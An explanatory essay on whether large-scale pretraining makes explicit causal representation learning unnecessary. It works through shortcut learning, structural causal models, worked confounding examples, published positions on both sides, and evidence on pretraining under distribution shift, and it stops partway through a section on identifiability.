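# Does large-scale pretraining make explicit causal representation learning unnecessary?

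## What each side claims, and the terms needed to judge it

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the quantities that produced raw data, and the causal relations among them, from the data itself. For a photograph, the quantities would include which animal stood in front of the camera, how far away it was and where the light came from. CRL researchers expect a model built on such quantities to keep working when conditions change.

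In large-scale pretraining, a laboratory trains one big network on a very broad collection of data with a simple predictive objective, such as guessing the next word of a text, and then reuses the network for many tasks. Nobody gives this pretrained model, often called a foundation model, a list of causes. Yet pretrained models now handle so many kinds of input that it is reasonable to ask whether recovering the causes explicitly is worthwhile. The answer depends on what "unnecessary" means, because a pretrained model might remove the need for explicit causal methods for one purpose but not for another.

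### A cow on the beach

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, gave to three photographs of cows. ClarifAI labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. It labelled a third photograph, also taken by the sea, "mammal" but not "cow".

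*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network must tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show beige desert, so the network can get most of its training pictures right with what the paper calls a "simple cheat", labelling green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that background colour is a very easy signal to use, and relying on it barely raises the training loss.

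The usual way of training a network gives it no reason to do otherwise. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the training examples and picks the predictor $g$ with the smallest average loss,

$$g^\star=\arg\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(g(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ a penalty for getting the label wrong. Nothing in the sum records where picture $i$ came from. Suppose the pictures come from two environments, an environment being one set of conditions under which somebody collects data (one country, say, or one hospital). In one environment 80% of the cows stand on grass, the figure that *Invariant Risk Minimization* uses. The remaining numbers are invented for illustration. In the other environment it is 90%, the camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and both environments contribute equally many pictures. The colour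 rule is then right 85% of the time. Let a rule based on the animal's shape be right 82% of the time everywhere, since some animals are small or half hidden. ERM, choosing between the two rules, takes colour. Now move to a coast where only 10% of the cows stand on grass and 10% of the camels on sand. The colour rule drops to 10% and the shape rule stays at 82%. (A real network would blend the two cues, but it would set the blend by the same pooled frequencies.)

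The move to the coast is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Colour is a shortcut because it predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, and traces many of deep learning's problems to them. The colour rule's accuracy moved from 80% to 90% between the two training environments, while the shape rule's stayed the same. This clue is lost when ERM pools the environments.

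Later papers sometimes retell the thought experiment as a real one. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, describes Beery and colleagues training a network to tell camels from cows, which they never did. Instead, they took 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest, trained a classifier on some of the locations, and tested it both there and at locations it had never seen. On pictures containing an animal, the error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Both errors fell by more than half, but the classifier still erred 2.4 times as often in new places, so the wider scenery cannot have been the only cause. Lighting, camera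 and viewing angle also differ between locations.

That classifier was itself pretrained on a modest scale, because Beery and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This pretraining did not close the gap, but the result doesn't show whether pretraining on thousands of times more data would. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the camera-trap pictures, together with pictures from the Serengeti, to study how recognition worsens when the geography changes.

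### Storks, births and a hidden cause

To say what makes colour the wrong cue and shape the right one, the causal side uses a formal language. A structural causal model (SCM) has a set of variables, a diagram of arrows between them without loops, and for each variable $X_i$ an assignment

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i,U_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{PA}_i$ denotes the parents of $X_i$, the variables with an arrow into it, and $U_i$ denotes everything else that affects $X_i$, which the model treats as independent random noise. The sign $:=$ means assignment, as in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left, and changing the left does not affect the right.

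Three variables are enough to show the use of this. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, recall that the number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate. Storks do not bring babies. Something else, such as economic development, may influence both. Let $Z$ be development, $X$ the stork population and $Y$ the birth rate, each as a deviation from its average, and suppose that

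$$Z:=U_Z,\qquad X:=-Z+U_X,\qquad Y:=-Z+U_Y,$$

with independent normal noise terms of variance 1. Development lowers both storks and births, and the diagram is $X\leftarrow Z\rightarrow Y$. A variable like $Z$, which influences two others and so makes them move together, is a confounder. It does the most harm when nobody has recorded it.

Somebody who sees only storks and births will find that they go together. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 1 and the variance of $X$ is 2, so the best forecast of $Y$ is $X/2$, and a country two units above average in storks should be one unit above average in births. As a forecast that is correct. An intervention is another matter. It sets a variable from outside, and in an SCM one carries it out by striking the variable's own assignment and putting a constant in its place, leaving the other assignments alone. If a ministry releases storks until $X=2$,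 the arrow from development to storks is gone, births still follow $Y:=-Z+U_Y$, and their expected value is 0. In the usual notation,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=2)]=0.$$

Suppose instead that storks cause births: $X$ has variance 2 from causes outside the model, and $Y:=X/2+V$, where $V$ is independent noise of variance $3/2$. The joint distribution of storks and births is the same as in the first model, so both models make the same forecasts, but in this one releasing storks raises births by one unit. We cannot distinguish the two models using the recorded data, or any amount of further data of the same kind. Schölkopf and colleagues make the general point that a causal model contains more information than a statistical one. A causal model specifies a distribution for each possible intervention, whereas a statistical model specifies only one.

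The cow picture has the same causal structure as the stork diagram. Habitat influences both the animal in the frame and the background, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. Leading a cow to the beach is an intervention that breaks this correlation.

### Recovering causes from pixels

In economics or medicine, the analyst usually starts with named variables, such as income or dose. A camera records only pixels, and no single pixel represents an object such as a cow. Schölkopf and colleagues centre their programme on getting from such data to causal variables, which are quantities in the generating process that somebody could in principle change one at a time. They write an observation as $X=G(S_1,\dots,S_n)$, where the $S_i$ are the causal variables and $G$ is an unknown function that turns them into a picture. The task is to infer the $S_i$ from $X$ and learn which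 of them cause which others. In one design they describe, an encoder compresses the picture to a few numbers that stand for the noise terms, a middle part applies the structural assignments to obtain the $S_i$, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those. Training makes the rebuilt picture resemble the original, but infinitely many choices of hidden variables reproduce the same data equally well, so further assumptions have to narrow the choice.

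The main assumption is that the world's mechanisms are independent modules, where a mechanism is the conditional distribution of a variable given its causes, $P(S_i\mid\mathbf{PA}_i)$. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about another. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations, where altitude $A$ affects average temperature $T$. The distribution of altitudes $P(A)$ will differ between Austria and Switzerland because their mountains differ, but $P(T\mid A)$ should be nearly the same because the same physics applies in both. The factorization $P(A)\,P(T\mid A)$ therefore has a part that carries over from one country to the other. The factorization $P(T)\,P(A\mid T)$ describes the same joint distribution, but neither of its parts carries over.

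From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that a small change in the world usually alters only a few of the factors, provided the distribution is written in its causal form. In their example, a robot's finger moves and makes an object fall. Only the positions of the finger and the object change among the causal variables, while many pixels change in the image. If the hypothesis is right, a model with the right factors has little to relearn after a shift, and the shifts themselves provide evidence about which factors are right, much as the change from 80% to 90% exposed the colour rule.

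The programme also sets a different target from ERM's. Where ERM minimises the average loss, Schölkopf and colleagues would minimise the worst loss over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments,

$$g^\star=\arg\min_{g}\ \max_{P^\dagger\in\mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P^\dagger}\big[\ell(g(X),Y)\big].$$

With the coast included in $\mathcal{E}$, the colour rule scores 10% at worst and the shape rule 82%, so the order of preference reverses.

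Schölkopf and colleagues accept that pretraining on a huge and diverse corpus can succeed. They describe it as one way to approximate the worst-case target, provided the corpus is varied enough to contain information about the other environments. They also consider why one shouldn't just train a huge model on all possible interventions, and concede that bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often beat the benchmarks for generalisation under shift, at least in the short term. But they argue that nobody can test beforehand whether the data were diverse enough, and that if they were not, the error on an unseen shift may be arbitrarily large. They add that a learner that ignores valid assumptions about the world should do worse than one that uses them.

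The warning about unseen shifts concerns guarantees, so good benchmark results cannot refute it. Causal methods carry the same risk whenever their training environments miss something. The remark about valid assumptions is a forecast, which can be tested by giving both kinds of learner the same data. The 2021 paper lists open problems for its own, causal side, including a lack of consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations and a shortage of algorithms that scale. In its table comparing kinds of model, only the purely statistical kind has a plain "yes" under learning from data, while the structural causal model has a question mark.

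### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a short, classic statement of the opposing case. Sutton finds a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which helps for a while, but progress levels off and a general method that uses more computation overtakes theirs. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding the game's special structure. Search and self-play succeeded in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed those built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even fewer built-in assumptions. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed representations based on edges and cylinders. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward),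 concludes that designers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, and should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself.

Applied to CRL, the argument is roughly that the assumption that the world divides into a few variables with independent mechanisms is one more piece of human theory, and that plain prediction on varied data will find whatever truth there is in it. A web-scale collection of pictures, for example, contains cows on beaches, in barns, on milk cartons and in cartoons. The colour rule makes many errors on such a collection, so on this view ERM will drop it without anyone labelling environments or drawing a causal graph. Supporters can also point to existing results. As early as 2020, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* acknowledged evidence that ERM was still the state of the art on many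 problems of generalisation under shift, even though this weakened the case for the alternative. The systems that have since transformed the field, including language models and image generators, came out of simple predictive objectives.

Sutton's lesson is a generalization from four fields, which he chose to support his case, and it concerns the long run. He grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a hospital with two thousand scans and a deadline next spring can accept the essay and still want causal methods. It is also debatable whether his objection applies to CRL, since he objects to building in discoveries but approves of building in the capacity to discover. A CRL method is a procedure for finding variables such as "animal" and "lighting", and what it builds in is an assumption about what those variables will be like. By Sutton's own account, modern vision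 networks kept convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which are also assumptions about images. The essay therefore does not reject CRL outright, but it does give a good reason to ask whether any CRL method improves with more data and computation as fast as its plain competitor does.

Sutton himself does not fully support the case for pretraining. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025, he called it an open question whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. Patel, who had set out to represent the other view, suggested that large language models have very robust world models. Sutton disagreed, saying they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

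### Who stands where

Bernhard Schölkopf, Francesco Locatello, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors set out the causal programme in 2021. Its boldest recent defence is *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), which Schölkopf also co-wrote. "The necessity of causality does not depend on model scale," it states. *Position* argues that a system which must be accurate, fair, robust and private all at once has to distinguish stable mechanisms from spurious associations, and that this cannot in general be done from observational data alone. It describes scaling as the dominant alternative position, whose supporters regard causal approaches as impractical.

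The defence is closer to that alternative than it sounds, because it relies on a distinction between explicit and implicit causal integration. Binkyte and colleagues define explicit integration as writing down a causal graph and training the model to respect it, and implicit integration as encouraging causal behaviour by other means, including diverse data. They acknowledge that explicit methods scale poorly as the graph grows, and that foundation models rely mostly on implicit ones. In their simulation of a hospital, where a model must predict which patients will be readmitted, the explicit method did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but the implicit method did better on a hospital that neither had seen. They stress that this is one synthetic dataset. But if varied training data already count as causal integration, a supporter of scaling can agree that causality is necessary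 without changing their approach, so the dispute should be about explicit integration.

Most of the organised discussion falls between the two positions. At AISTATS 2026, a conference on AI and statistics, David Inouye, Bryon Aragam and Murat Kocaoglu organised the workshop *Causality in the Age of AI Scaling*, held in Tangier on 5 May. Its central question was whether causal abilities can "emerge from scale alone" and, if not, what explicit causal modelling can contribute. The organisers accepted that recent breakthroughs had come overwhelmingly from scaling simple predictive objectives, and asked for work that would combine the two approaches. Locatello and Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind were among the keynote speakers. Mihaela van der Schaar of Cambridge also spoke, and van der Schaar Lab's *AISTATS 2026* gives her title as "Scaling Causal Reasoning". A month earlier, Dominik Janzing,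 Zhijing Jin and others had met at Schloss Dagstuhl for the seminar *Causality and Large Language Models*. The organisers' programme refers to improvements in reasoning from training language models on causally designed data or pairing them with causal tools.

Some work in this middle ground applies pretraining to the causal problem itself. *Arrow* (2026) pretrains one model for causal discovery, the task of inferring the arrows between variables that are already known. The model is trained on a large number of synthetic datasets and then applied to new ones, whereas older methods solve each dataset from scratch. This work is hard to assign to either side, because the model learns from large-scale training but creating its training data requires knowledge of SCMs.

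### Four claims in one word

Somebody who says that pretraining makes CRL unnecessary may be making any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The prediction claim is that pretrained models predict as well under distribution shift as models with causal structure. It is supported if a pretrained model with plain ERM on top matches or beats causal methods in environments neither has seen, given equal data and tuning. The support is stronger if the model also shows effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under shift than its ordinary test accuracy predicts. Otherwise, the model may simply be better at everything. Evidence against the claim would be a shift that severely reduces the pretrained model's accuracy but not the causal model's, or a shortcut that persists as models and datasets grow. Whether an environment is unseen can be hard to judge, because it depends on the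 pretraining data. If that data already contained a thousand cows on beaches, a beach is not a shift for that model. Defenders of scaling will answer that pretraining is meant to work this way, which is a fair answer for common shifts but assumes what needs to be proved for rare ones.

The encoding claim is that pretrained models come to represent causal variables without being explicitly trained to. To test it, researchers train a probe, a small model that tries to predict some quantity, such as the distance to an object, from the pretrained model's frozen features (its internal activations, read out without changing its weights). A successful probe supports the claim, and the support is stronger if the probe is very simple, if it still works in unfamiliar scenes, and if altering the encoded distance changes the model's output as altering the real distance would. The claim is weakened if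 the probe works only where distance correlates with something else, such as height in the picture, or if the features mix distance and lighting so thoroughly that neither can be varied alone. CRL requires variables that can be changed separately, so features that merely contain the information are not enough.

The intervention claim is that pretrained models correctly predict the effects of interventions. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Any language model will get that right, but so many people have written about umbrellas that the answer proves little. Convincing support would require correct predictions about interventions whose outcomes no training text reports, checked against actual experiments. Evidence against the claim would be a model that answers familiar questions correctly but fails when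 the association in the data and the causal effect run in opposite directions. So far, scale alone has not settled the matter. *When Does Pre-Trained Capacity Help Causal Learning?* (2026) compared language models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on a standard benchmark for estimating treatment effects and got mixed results, but it used only two small models and three repetitions, too few to show much either way. Its more lasting point is that estimating such effects from observational data requires assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, that a language model's features do not guarantee.

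The prediction and intervention claims are easy to confuse. In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) use "interventional accuracy" to mean how well a model predicts $Y$ from $X$ after something in the system has changed, which is prediction under shift. Predicting what the change will do to $Y$ is a different task. They observe that this second task is the one that matters to a doctor or a minister, who wants to influence outcomes as well as foresee them.

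The last claim, the added-value claim, is that explicit causal methods add nothing once good pretrained features are available. The right test keeps the features fixed and varies what is put on top of them. The claim holds if a plain classifier does as well as every causal method across many shifts, and fails if a causal component brings a reliable gain that an equally large component without the causal idea does not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports the kind of result that would count against the claim. It adds a small module to pretrained language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which splits their features into separate factors, and uses the combined model to score answers to mathematical problems. It reports better robustness, with training time rising from 6.2 to 6.5 hours in its main mathematical experiment.

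One of the four claims can easily hold while another fails. A model that has learned to forecast births from stork numbers in many countries will forecast well in a new country as long as development still drives both, so it can satisfy the prediction claim there. But if it is used to predict how a stork-breeding programme would affect births, it will be wrong by exactly the amount computed above.

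Or suppose a vision model's frozen features encode the animal's shape perfectly, so that a probe can read it off. A classifier fitted to those features by ERM, using only pictures from farms and deserts, relies on colour and fails on pictures from beaches. For this model, the encoding claim is true but the prediction claim is false. The added-value claim is also false, because a causal method that picked out shape from the same features would fix the failure.

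The prediction claim can also be true while the added-value claim is false, even when nothing fails. A pretrained model may beat every causal model that starts from scratch, as the prediction claim requires, and the same pretrained model with a causal component may beat both. If the only data are records of storks and births, the added-value claim is true, but only because neither the pretrained model nor any causal method can work out from them what releasing storks would do.

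## Which failures more data can remove

Supporters of scaling expect varied data to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, such as recognizing a cow by the grass behind it. That is reasonable in this case, because every picture also shows the cow's shape. But sometimes the data don't contain the stable cue, and then the number of examples matters much less.

### Shorts and ice cream

A commenter in the forum thread *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* quotes and disputes an argument that diverse data cannot solve distribution shift. (OOD is short for out-of-distribution, and an x-risk is a threat to humanity's existence.) The argument, loosely adapted from a remark by Krueger and colleagues, concerns people who wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny. Let $X=1$ mean that somebody wears shorts, $Y=1$ that they buy ice cream, and $Z=1$ that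 it is sunny. A person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not. The model's data include $X$ and $Y$ but not $Z$.

The best forecast for somebody in shorts is then an average of the two rates,

$$P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1)=0.90\,P(Z{=}1\mid X{=}1)+0.25\,P(Z{=}0\mid X{=}1).$$

The weights are the shares of sunny and sunless days among the days when people wear shorts. The version in the thread mistakenly uses $P(Z)$, the share of sunny days among all days. Suppose a southern town has sun on 60% of days, and people there wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 30% of sunless ones. Out of 100 days, a typical resident wears shorts on 48 sunny days and 12 sunless ones, so 80% of the records of people wearing shorts come from sunny days. The correct forecast is $0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.25=77\%$. Weighting by $P(Z)$ would give 64%, which is the answer to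 a different question.

In a second town, in the north, only 20% of the shorts-wearing records are sunny, so the right forecast there is $0.2\times0.90+0.8\times0.25=38\%$. If a laboratory pools equal numbers of such records from both towns and trains by ERM, the prediction with the smallest average loss (squared or logarithmic) is the pooled frequency, 57.5%. This is 19.5 points too low in the south and 19.5 too high in the north.

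A million more records in the same proportions would only make the 57.5% estimate more precise. Including records from the place where the model will be used is not enough either. If the north supplies 1% of the records and the south the rest, the pooled forecast is 76.6%, about twice the correct figure for the north. The relation between input and answer changes from one region to the other, which machine-learning researchers call concept shift. A record that says only "shorts" contains no feature whose relation to the answer stays the same in both.

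The argument's conclusion is that without environment labels, ERM can never learn a model free of "causal confusion", meaning mistakes about what causes what. This conflates two failures, a wrong forecast and a wrong idea of what shorts do. Richer data can often correct the forecast.

### What the surrounding data give away

The commenter objects that a deep network can discover variables that nobody recorded, such as "something that is a confounder of shorts, sunscreen, and ice-cream". If the records also list sunscreen, a network can use it as a stand-in for the sun. A co-author of the argument replies that a model trained on a fixed dataset can propose such variables but cannot determine which of them, or which of their values, are correct without environment labels or data from interventions. Forecasting does not require this. A network can shift its forecast from 25% towards 90% when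 sunscreen appears without identifying whether the underlying cause is sun, heat or the school holidays.

A related reply appeals to compression. Sunglasses, crowded pools, dry pavements and ice cream all vary together, and a model that has to predict all of them can represent them more compactly with one internal variable for the weather than with a separate rule for every pair. As models grow and fit their data more closely, that variable should replace the separate rules. This is plausible for a web-sized corpus, which records many effects of the weather, but the argument doesn't apply to a table with two columns.

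Even two columns can reveal something if several rows come from the same place. Suppose a model receives ten earlier shorts-wearing records from an unnamed town, eight of which ended in a purchase, and that the south and the north were equally likely beforehand. The odds in favour of the south are then

$$\left(\frac{0.77}{0.38}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.23}{0.62}\right)^{2}\approx 39 \text{ to } 1,$$

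and the forecast for the next person in shorts is $0.975\times0.77+0.025\times0.38$, or about 76%. Nobody has labelled the town or measured the weather, yet the forecast is within a point of the southern figure.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, built a training method on this idea. At each step they pick one environment at random, draw a sequence of examples from it, and train a network to predict each label from its input together with the inputs that came earlier in the sequence. In use, inputs from a new environment arrive one by one, and the network treats those it has already received as context. With no context, they prove, the ideal predictor of this kind coincides with the pooled ERM predictor. As a context $C_t$ of $t$ inputs from a training environment grows, the predictor's expected loss falls to that of one given the environment $E$ outright,

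$$\lim_{t\to\infty}H(Y\mid X,C_t)=H(Y\mid X,E),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains. The proof assumes that a long enough context reveals whatever matters about the environment.

Their context has no labels, so in the ice cream case it would list who wore shorts but not who bought anything. That list can still help identify the region. If northerners dress by the same habits as southerners, the figures above imply that they have sun on 3 days in 35 and wear shorts on about 34% of days, against 60% in the south. Shorts on eight days out of ten would then favour the south by about 33 to 1, treating the days as independent.

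Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. In one, the task is to recognise handwritten characters, and each writer is an environment. Plain ERM got 79.3% right for writers it had never met. The new method got 78.7% with no context and 87.2% with 25 unlabelled characters in the same hand, while accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.8% to 69.3%. The same architecture without context did no better than plain ERM, so the architecture does not explain the gain. On slides of possible tumours from different hospitals, however, the method reached 92.0% with no context and 90.7% with 25 slides, against 68.6% for ERM. The benefit there must have come from how the model was trained, because context from the new hospital added nothing.

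Their test with mixed writers matters more for the dispute than these scores. When they built the training sequences from a mixture of writers, the advantage over ERM with 25 characters of context shrank from 7.9 points to 1.8. (On the tumour slides, mixing made almost no difference.) The method therefore relies on knowing which examples belong together, which is a weak form of the environment labels that ERM would need according to the argument. Language models get much of this grouping without added labels, since a web page keeps its sentences together and the rest of the page often shows where the writer is. A laboratory that shuffles individual rows of a table loses this information.

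Context also helps only in environments somewhat like those in training. Suppose half the shorts-wearing records in a third town are sunny, so that the right forecast is 57.5%, but the model allows for only the two climates it was trained on. After 1,000 such records with 575 purchases, the odds favour the north by more than four million to one, because 575 purchases, though very unlikely at either rate, are less unlikely at 38% than at 77%. The model then forecasts 38% with great confidence, which is 19.5 points too low. Training on many climates removes this failure, so the supporters of scaling are right here that variety is what matters. Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for new environments, but only for data with a simple bell-shaped structure and for environments whose settings are close enough to those seen in training. They also warn that such a model may adapt to a harmful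 correlation that happens to predict well in one environment.

### What a perfect forecast leaves out

Suppose that only the sun affects whether people buy ice cream, so that in the same weather people buy it equally often whether or not they wear shorts. In the southern town, people in shorts still buy it 77% of the time, while people in other clothes buy it 44.5% of the time, because only 30% of the days when they wear other clothes are sunny. With enough southern records or enough context, a model will predict both figures correctly.

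An ice cream seller who reads the difference as an effect will hand out free shorts and hope for 32.5 points more. But if the seller puts the whole town in shorts, the sun still shines on 60% of days, and the purchase rate is

$$P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))=0.6\times0.90+0.4\times0.25=64\%,$$

exactly what it was before the giveaway. This is the calculation that the formula in the thread performs. Weighting by $P(Z)$ is correct for the effect of putting people in shorts when the sun is the only confounder, and incorrect for forecasting what people who chose shorts will do.

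More context cannot close the gap between 77% and 64%, because 77% is already the right forecast for people who dress themselves. The two-column records, like those of storks and births, also fit a world in which wearing shorts causes people to buy ice cream. The commenter in *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* partly agrees, pointing out that Mendel inferred the factors behind inheritance long before anyone could alter a gene, so discovering a hidden cause does not bring the power to change it. The argument's author replies that Mendel needed interventions to discover those factors, presumably meaning his deliberate crosses of pea plants.

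Some supporters of scaling answer that developers can go on training a model after they release it. For forecasts this is a good answer. Once the shorts are out, the model will receive records of people who wear them in the rain, and its forecast will drift down from 77%. The new figure holds only while the giveaway lasts, however, so the model has traded an old correlation for a new one. If the seller instead chooses at random who gets shorts and records the choice, a comparison of the two groups shows that the effect is zero, and plain ERM can learn that from the records. What makes the difference is the experiment. (A language model may also have read that shorts do not make people hungry, which is a matter of what its training text contains.)

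### Pretraining on good data, fine-tuning on bad

Most users of a pretrained model fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for their own task, and that dataset may be biased. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examines which failures pretraining can still prevent. It distinguishes shifts that bring in inputs the task data could not reasonably have contained, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones, from shifts that only change how often familiar inputs occur. Reversing the backgrounds of the cows and camels would only change frequencies, because the training pictures already included a few cows on sand and camels on grass.

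A small theorem explains why the distinction should matter. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$ that somebody trains by gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, starting from weights $w_{\text{init}}$ that pretraining supplied. Suppose that the task inputs all lie in a subspace $W$, so that some directions of variation never occur in them, and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, training converges to

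$$\hat w=w^*+\operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ depends on the task data alone and the last term is the part of the starting weights at right angles to $W$. The reason is that every gradient step is a combination of task inputs and so stays within $W$. With two features, one for the daytime scene and one for headlights that appear only at night, training on daytime pictures moves the weight on the scene and never touches the weight on headlights. By day, pretraining has no influence on the final classifier. By night, it supplies the whole of the headlight weight.

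Deep networks are not linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the pattern by experiment. They fitted a line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under a shift for 78 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet. They then measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models, which is how far each lay above that line. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, some pretrained models lay well above it. On ImageNet-V2, a later test set of very similar photographs, the highest effective robustness was 1.80 percentage points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

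Natural test sets differ in many ways at once, so the team also made four shifts by hand. In one, they gave half of the training pictures a faint tint specific to their class, and gave the rest and all the test pictures random tints. In another, they made 500 classes rare in training and common in the test. The other two used test pictures of a kind absent from training, tinted in one case and upside down in the other. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision models, one of them CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), in several ways. Effective robustness was substantial for the unseen tints and the upside-down pictures, but close to zero for the misleading tint and the changed class frequencies.

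Their results include an exception that fits the explanation. Pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training pictures carried the tint of their class. Randomly tinted pictures were then so rare that they were almost a new kind of input, and a pretrained model may learn more from a few examples.

The evidence from natural images is weaker. The team trained a classifier to tell ImageNet from each new test set, and used it to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Pretraining helped far more on the unfamiliar sketches than on the familiar ones, even after an adjustment for difficulty, but only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as familiar. In ImageNet-V2, 8,080 of the 10,000 pictures counted as unfamiliar, and pretraining helped very little with those either. The team suggests that these photographs may just be harder. So pretraining can help with unfamiliar input, but it doesn't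 always. It can even do harm, since a model pretrained on ImageNet, where tennis balls are a class, stays sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a task that doesn't involve them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that bias in a dataset is a fundamental limitation that more pretraining data or larger models cannot overcome. Their results support this for a model fully fine-tuned on the biased data, with settings chosen for the best accuracy on that data. When they fine-tuned CLIP with a very low learning rate or for only a few passes, it kept much of its robustness to the misleading tint, but its overall accuracy was lower. Using a model without fine-tuning, as is now common with the largest models, avoids the biased task data entirely. The experiments did not vary bias in the pretraining corpus, which is a separate problem.

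A small amount of data can fix the biased case. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a hair-colour classifier can use sex as a cue and fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA made it hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Researchers then took pictures of women only and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour and everything else unchanged. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these pictures gave high accuracy and much better results for the group it classified worst. Models trained from scratch needed many more of the edited pictures to approach the same accuracy.

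This result supports both sides. Pretraining helped the classifier generalize from women to men, even though the 64 pictures included no men. But the edited pairs are interventions on hair colour, made by people who had already decided which variable should matter. A simpler set of 64 pictures of women, balanced between blond and non-blond, also worked well, though less well than the edited pairs, so the interventions were useful but not essential.

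### Sorting a given shift

Someone planning to use a model in a new setting can find out which of these problems they face before paying for more data. A single shift may involve several. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a satellite-image benchmark in which the training images date from 2002 to 2012, the test images date from 2016 and 2017, and some regions are scarce in the training data. Pretraining corrected errors on largely different images than retraining the last layer on region-balanced data did, and combining the two methods worked best. It is therefore worth running all the checks below, even if an early one reveals a problem.

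1. Mix unlabelled inputs from the new place with the training inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. Inputs that it separates easily are unseen ones. A model with broader pretraining may handle them, and a small labelled sample will show whether it does.

2. Among the inputs that look familiar, label a few hundred and compare them with similar training inputs, separately for each known environment or group. If the outcomes within each group are as frequent as before and only the sizes of the groups have changed, the mixture has shifted. The remedy is to rebalance the task data, to tell the model which environment it is in, or to supply enough context for it to work that out. More data in the old proportions will not help.

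3. If the outcomes have changed within a group, suspect a hidden cause. In a dull summer, when only half of the southern shorts-wearing records are sunny, the purchase rate falls from 77% to 57.5% although the town and the shorts are the same. Somebody then has to record the weather, or something that follows it closely, or keep collecting fresh labels.

4. Ask who will act on the model's output, and whether the action will alter one of its inputs. The seller's model could pass all the earlier checks on the morning of the giveaway and be 13 points out by the afternoon. To predict what the giveaway will do, the seller needs a trial, or causal assumptions strong enough to replace one.

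## What theory says a pretrained model can recover, and what a robust one must contain

Supporters of scaling expect that a model that has to predict enough different things will find the hidden variables behind them. Identifiability theorems state when the data and a training objective determine those variables, and how much ambiguity remains. Newer theorems assume a system that already performs well under many shifts and show what it must have learned.

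### Lighting, distance and a rotation

Let two hidden variables generate a photograph, the brightness of the light $Z_1$ and the distance to the object $Z_2$. Both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now define

$$\hat Z_1=\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat Z_2=\frac{Z_2-Z_1}{\sqrt2},$$

which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The new variables also have variance 1, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(\operatorname{Var}Z_2-\operatorname{Var}Z_1)=0$, so they too are independent standard normals. A program that draws photographs from $(Z_1,Z_2)$ can take $(\hat Z_1,\hat Z_2)$ instead, undo the rotation and draw the same photographs with the same frequencies. No collection of photographs, however large, favours one description over the other.

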